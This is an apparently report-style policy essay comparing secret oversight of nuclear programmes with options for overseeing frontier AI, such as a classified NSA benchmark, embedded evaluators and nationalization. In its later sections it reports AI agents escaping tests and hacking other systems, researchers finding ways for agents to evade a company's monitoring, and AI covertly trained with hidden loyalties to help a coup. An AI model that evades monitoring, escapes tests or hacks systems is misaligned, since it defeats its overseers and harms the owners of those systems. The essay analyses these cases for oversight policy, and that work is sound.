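The control of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium has been a more qualified success. There is no confirmed theft of enough material for a bomb from an American government plant. Guards and staff checks help, and so does inspectors' ability to weigh the material and compare the result with the records. Naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and between 1988 and 1990 the programme's headquarters carried out five audits of how its laboratories handled fuel. The audits included checks on whether the laboratories could account for the fuel.

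Weighing is not precise enough to prove that nothing is missing. With the 0.5 per cent error that Ayres described, a plant handling 1,000 kilograms of plutonium could lose 5 kilograms without anyone noticing, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6. In the 1960s a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that made fuel for the navy could not account for about 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and investigators never established whether someone had stolen it.

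In July 2012, three opponents of nuclear weapons, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building where the government stored most of its highly enriched uranium. They stole nothing, but their break-in revealed broken cameras and a slow response by the guards, and Congress held public hearings about it.

### A committee with clearance and power

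Congress dealt with atomic secrecy by giving a few members access to the secrets. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, had nine members from each chamber. The committee received all legislation mainly about atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". From 1951 the commission also had to give the committee 30 days' notice before sharing secret atomic data with another country, which gave committee members a chance to stop the exchange.

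The committee used these powers vigorously, and its members took part in decisions while officials were still making them. In the 1950s they fought the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, when he withheld information, and he turned down another term in 1958. They approved his successor, John McCone, only after he promised to run the commission in ways they supported. The Congressional Research Service cites scholars who considered the committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress.

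Other legislators learned much less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but found out how many atomic weapons the military had, and where they were, only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. A single committee also wrote the bills for both chambers, so members of Congress had fewer competing proposals to choose from.

The committee was enthusiastic about the technology it oversaw. From 1949 it urged the commission to expand its programmes, and from 1955 it urged it to build civilian power stations faster. Symington said he was shocked by how close the committee was to the commission and the Pentagon, and by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, the founder of Naval Reactors. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

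That charge describes the committee's aims fairly but oversimplifies its independence. Its members often pushed the executive branch to spend more on nuclear energy than it wanted to. They had the knowledge and power to challenge officials, but before the 1970s they showed more interest in reactor delays than in reactor safety. When members began to disagree about safety and the future of nuclear power, the committee lost influence, and Congress abolished it in August 1977.

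The Senate and House intelligence committees, created in 1976 and 1977 after the Church Committee's investigation, have the same right to be "fully and currently informed" as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. But they never gained the Joint Committee's monopoly over legislation, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of veto the Joint Committee had used. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested either a new joint committee modelled on the atomic energy committee or committees that controlled both policy and spending. Congressional leaders rejected both ideas, according to Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* (2005).

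Legislators with clearance may also discover a problem and be unable to tell the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew this was false but could not say so. Newspapers revealed the collection that June, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

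### Four conditions for good oversight

The programmes with better records had most of four things: inspectors independent of the people running the work, power to stop it, a safe way to report problems, and eventual disclosure. Each depends on the others. Healy could have postponed the Hanford test, but he was helping to run it. A naval inspector who stops a job at a shipyard does not have to explain to his own manager why the work is late.

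People who see problems also need someone to report them to. Parker put his doubts about the Hanford test in a secret report that the people downwind could not read. An engineer at Naval Reactors can take an objection to the director, but someone who thinks the director is wrong needs an outside body, such as GAO, with clearance to see the evidence and permission to publish its conclusions.

Disclosure decades later helps historians more than patients or people who lived nearby, and it does little to restrain officials who expect to have retired by then. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) recommended that whenever a secret programme puts citizens at risk, officials should ensure they can give a timely public account once the need for secrecy has passed. This requires good records, which the radiation programmes often failed to keep.

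An unclassified industry can lack all four conditions. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear power stations for years. Two years earlier, an engineer who had inspected one of its reactors had told the Japanese government about hidden damage, and the regulator had given his name to the company. That regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. The United States had abandoned this arrangement in 1974, but Japan kept it until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

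## Would security control improve the oversight of AI?

Part of the oversight of AI in the United States is already secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 after AI models became much better at hacking, lets the NSA use a classified standard to decide which new models need special handling. People who want the state to go further argue that it can do four things that companies and private auditors can't do well or at all: compel developers to open their models to inspection, protect the models from theft, test them using secret knowledge, and slow a race between companies. Critics fear that secrecy would shut out the people most likely to notice a mistake. Whether oversight would improve depends largely on how far the state goes, since it can test a model without owning the company that built it.

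### Access and protection from theft

A private auditor sees only what a developer agrees to show, while a government with the right law can demand documents, question staff and punish people who lie. The American government does not yet have such a law for AI, and an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme without a basis in statute.

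But the power to compel access does not depend on secrecy. Drug and vehicle safety regulators have that power and work under published rules that courts and journalists can examine. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with the order's reliance on an intelligence agency. The need for access is therefore a better argument for legislation than for security control.

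Access also achieves little unless somebody can interpret the results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that the people able to test the most capable ("frontier") models increasingly work in the private sector, and that there is no settled science of testing them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, nevertheless suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry from scratch.

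Theft is a stronger reason to involve security agencies. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states was not yet feasible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Security agencies can help protect AI without the state taking charge of it. Trump's June memorandum told them to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*), but left both in private hands. The agencies also lose secrets of their own. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A single national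 project would be easier to guard than five companies, but one break-in would give a thief access to everything.

### Secret knowledge and the race

Some dangers are hard to test without classified information. To judge whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator must know which of its answers are correct, and most company employees can't legally see that information. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The agency tested Claude in a secure setting and gave the company a list of warning signs that engineers without security clearances could use. In 2025, Anthropic and the agency announced software that sorted harmless nuclear questions from worrying ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

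This case supports the claim that the state has knowledge companies need, but it also shows that officials can share the useful part without taking over the developer. Sharing knowledge about hacking would be harder, because it changes quickly and an intelligence agency may want to keep a newly discovered software flaw for its own use.

The argument about racing is that companies cut corners because a rival may overtake them, and that a government could stop this by setting one pace for all. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

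Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6, the other has 0.5, and both choose full safety, which is 1. Subtracting safety from capability gives the leader a score of −0.4 and the other team a score of −0.5. The weaker team can win by cutting its safety to 0.8, which raises its score to −0.3 but creates a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The leader then has a reason to cut its own safety. In the full model, more teams or greater hostility between them can increase the danger.

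Merging the American companies would reduce the number of teams, but the new project would still compete with China, probably with more hostility than the companies had shown one another. As Gideon Futerman argued, the sense of emergency behind such a project would also make it hard to slow down. The state can make American companies wait for each other, but it would need an agreement with China to make Chinese companies wait too. The Pentagon's instruction in January 2026 to put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" suggests that the state may not want to wait either.

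### Secret agencies and opaque models

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for one of the main dangers. Even the people who build modern AI find it hard to understand, since nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from billions of weights, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to see what security agencies do. When an agency uses AI, a legislator may be unable to learn what the system did, and an official who knows may be unable to explain why it did it. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks argues that this weakens the checks that keep secret work lawful and competent.

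The models would also be opaque in private companies, so only the secrecy counts against security control. Congress can partly address the secrecy by clearing some of its members and staff to see classified information. Deeks has proposed treating the riskiest security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, which the president must approve and report to Congress. This would give a few legislators a chance to object. They would still need technical help to know what to ask, and, like Senator Wyden in 2013, they might be unable to tell the public what they had learned.

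Anton Leicht adds that securitization could deprive AI policy of dissent from outside experts and be difficult to reverse. A researcher who thinks a company is hiding a problem can now resign and publish a warning, and researchers elsewhere can often test the company's model. Under security control, an employee with a security clearance who described a classified flaw could go to prison, and outside researchers could not test the model to check the claim.

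Companies suppress dissent too. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. The company dropped the practice after reporters revealed it. A secret agency could offer its staff a protected way to object, as the navy's reactor programme does, but reporters would be less likely to find out if the agency punished someone for objecting.

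Leicht's warning about irreversibility fits secrecy better than other kinds of control. President Wilson took control of America's railways in December 1917, and the government returned them to their owners in March 1920. Congress let private companies into nuclear power after eight years of state monopoly. But the rule that nuclear information can be classified from the moment it is created has lasted since 1946. Citizens may not know that a secret programme is worth opening up, which can make it harder for them to campaign for change than it was for the railway owners, who knew what they had lost.

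### Lower safety thresholds and concentrated power

A risk threshold is the amount of danger society agrees to accept. For nuclear reactors, American regulators aim for less than one serious accident to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation. AI has no agreed equivalent. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, argue that developers and some AI safety groups have filled this gap with talk of an arms race and speculative catastrophe. They say this encourages the armed forces to adopt models that would fail the tests required of other critical military equipment.

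This is an argument against racing more than against the armed forces. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet the standards that defence and nuclear engineers already use, which are often stricter than anything AI companies have accepted. A security agency that enforced those standards would improve technical oversight, but its leaders would find it difficult to apply them to a system they badly wanted.

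A centralized project could also give too much power to whoever controlled it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. Capable AI could do much of their work, and its makers might secretly train it to obey one person. If a single project had far better AI than anyone else, no other institution would have the means to resist it, or even to check its systems for hidden loyalties.

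Private companies create a version of the same danger. Aschenbrenner argued that he would rather trust the government's chain of command and constitutional checks with superintelligence than a company's chief executive. An elected president has more legitimacy than an executive chosen only within a company. But the president already commands the armed forces and the police, while a chief executive is limited by rival companies and the law. If the state also controlled the best AI, there would be one less outside limit on both the state and the AI, and each has few.

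### How the framework under Executive Order 14409 works

The June order provides a real case of a security agency judging AI. The Federal Register's text describes a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting civilian and military officials.
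3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can repair important systems, such as those of hospitals and banks.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, but not necessarily before the public one. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could pass it and still help someone make a biological weapon.

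Officials finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but private, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and the White House would not say who else had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner did not know whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which may have their own testers.

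About 100 organisations have early access to models, but the government has not published why it chose them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls this an industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and small firms have no way to argue for access. She accepts that governments should review dangerous models and keep some tests secret. But the government used to publish the key length it permitted for encryption exports while keeping its assessment methods classified, and she thinks AI developers could have a similar public threshold.

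A published threshold has its own problems. Earlier federal rules set one at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A company can calculate this number before training starts, but it can also train a model just below the threshold and then improve it with little extra computing. De Mooy would use a public number only to decide which models to examine more closely. She also notes that tests of single models miss dangers that arise when many AI agents work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

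### A voluntary scheme with pressure behind it

Because the order rules out mandatory licensing, the framework can't compel a company to submit a model, delay its release or correct a fault. Yet on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which apparently prompted the decision, and the government had no formal test or agreed threshold to apply.

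Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which makes it hard to run a service open to the public. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that the law fits AI models poorly. The category that would have covered model weights was part of the Biden administration's abandoned rule.

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that restricting Mythos may have been justified. Its main concern is that a president could abuse the scheme by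 secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or by holding back a company's product to help a competitor. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it.

The scheme has meant less information for the public. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). De Mooy writes that days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, considers CAISI's voluntary testing sufficient and warns that any new checkpoint will become a political tool.

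Another article in Just Security takes nearly the opposite view, calling the classified benchmark a sturdy foundation that the administration weakened by refusing to make review compulsory. The two positions can be reconciled, because a secret process that depends on informal pressure can be too weak to stop a reckless company and still strong enough to punish one the president dislikes.

### What the Federation of American Scientists would change

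The Federation of American Scientists has proposed two changes that would keep the benchmark secret. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA helps both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Officials would still make the final decision.

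Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. This would let a rejected hospital or bank see why it did not qualify.

The assessors would be independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors several of the centres and includes the NSA. The NSA is supposed to both judge models and adopt the best ones quickly, which is a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. An assessor that answered to a civilian department or to Congress would be a stronger check.

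De Mooy's proposals would do more for public oversight. She wants a model to go ahead automatically if the government misses its deadline, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, none of which would reveal how to attack a computer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

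Outside the security agencies, the closest scrutiny of AI now comes from evaluators the companies have invited in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluation group, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

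METR published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports five days later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR was free to say this, but the public has to trust its account of the withheld examples.

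In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An earlier exercise suggests that such access can reveal gaps in a company's monitoring. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring one important kind of training. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training of its most capable models.

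That was technical oversight in the full sense, since outsiders found a fault and OpenAI corrected it, but OpenAI was free not to. Bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can punish the bank, and METR has no such backing. Evaluators who want to be invited back may also hesitate to embarrass the company, although METR's review of Anthropic shows little sign of this.

The companies' September accord with Trump will bring in more auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord's text says the measures may eventually become law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to set minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

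The director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force that negotiated these dates. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported in October that the director would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian consumer protection agency. The task force has told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. An intelligence chief is therefore supervising a mostly civilian safety scheme but has no new power to enforce it.

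### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has given compulsory powers to a civilian body, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and appoint independent experts. Companies can challenge its decisions in court.

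The Commission has yet to show how well it can use these powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may have no authority over a model when its developers know least about it.

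Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a company can keep a model out of Europe. The EU AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the United States moved its best models into a secret programme, the EU, the only regulator with broad compulsory powers over them, would probably no longer be able to monitor them.

### From binding rules to directed contractors

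A legislature could go beyond voluntary testing without handing AI to the NSA. It could require developers of the most capable models to guard their weights to a set standard, vet the staff who handle them and report thefts. Inspectors could order a company to fix a weakness, which nobody can do under the present framework. Owners of American nuclear power plants already run them under similar security rules.

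Such rules would need some secrecy, because a published account of a company's defences would help a thief. The nuclear case suggests that this secrecy might spread to evidence the public needs to judge safety. The Mothers for Peace won a study of a possible attack on Diablo Canyon but could not see the evidence behind its conclusion. A law could reduce this risk by protecting security details while requiring developers to publish safety test results. An outsider with a security clearance could settle disputes over what belongs in each category.

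In a more controlled arrangement, companies would keep their staff and laboratories but build what the state ordered. Contractors already run the navy's reactor laboratories this way. Andreas Kruck, a political scientist who has studied governments' use of private security companies, describes a trade-off between competence and control. Governments hire private firms to do things the state can't. The more a government depends on these firms, the more power they have to resist its orders. But if the government directs them too closely, they may lose the freedom and people that made them useful.

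The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed this pattern. Military users depended on Claude, so Anthropic could try to set conditions, and the government responded by punishing the company and seeking several suppliers. Competition among suppliers weakens any one company's power to refuse, even when it has good reasons. An engineer at a government-directed contractor who thinks a model is unsafe needs protection from both the employer and the government.

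Kruck's trade-off is especially awkward for oversight because the state needs private experts to inspect AI as well as to build it. Many of them might leave if the work became secret or military. A government could train its own inspectors and pay them well, but they would need years to match what the companies know, and AI capabilities change within months.

### Safeguards for a single project

A single state project would put AI development, testing and security under one authority. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought found the effects on security and the race to build AGI uncertain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) A merger would end competition between Western companies but might provoke China, and one project could fund better defences but would attract more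 determined spies. Forethought leaned against centralization because the concentration of power seemed the clearest effect.

To make such a project safer, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, having independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities. In an American project, Congress and the courts could have their own technical staff and their own copies of a model, so that they did not depend on the president's account of it. The project would also need the features that served the navy's reactor programme well, including inspectors who can stop work and a director with a long fixed term.

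These safeguards conflict with the project's reasons for existing. Giving more groups access to the weights makes theft easier, and letting more bodies stop work makes it harder to stay ahead of a rival. Leaders who had created the project in an emergency would be under pressure to weaken both safeguards. The safeguards are most likely to last if a law sets them out before work begins and makes the project's funding depend on them.

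In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international alternative to a national project, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Member states would run it together and ban such work elsewhere. The proposal resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, and it would end the race between countries that a national project leaves in place. But it would require the United States and China to trust each other's inspections, a problem that negotiators failed to solve in 1946.

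### Nationalization

Nationalization would go further than a contract by giving the state ownership of the companies or their frontier work. Its supporters can point out that a public owner would have no shareholders demanding a quick return. It could cancel a dangerous model without going bankrupt, and use its profits to support the many workers AI may replace. Voters could also remove the politicians responsible, whereas they have no vote on a company's board.

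However, publicly owned projects still face pressure to take risks. The US government owned the Hanford nuclear site, yet the Atomic Energy Commission released radioactive iodine over people living nearby. A government that owned its country's only frontier AI developer would suffer politically if it admitted that its models were unsafe, and would have less reason to keep a strong regulator. Evaluators would also be unable to compare companies building similar systems and ask why one catches a fault that another misses.

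Congress would have to authorize a takeover. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the authority. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president the much narrower power to put government orders ahead of a company's other work. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the state takes, so buying the leading AI companies would be extremely expensive.

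Staff would be harder to acquire than buildings and chips. The government can buy a company's weights, but it can't require the researchers to stay, and some would move to countries that let them publish or earn more. The state might own the models while knowing less than their former owners about how to test them. It could limit this loss of expertise by taking over only the most dangerous work and leaving the rest of the industry open, provided its inspectors could move between the two.
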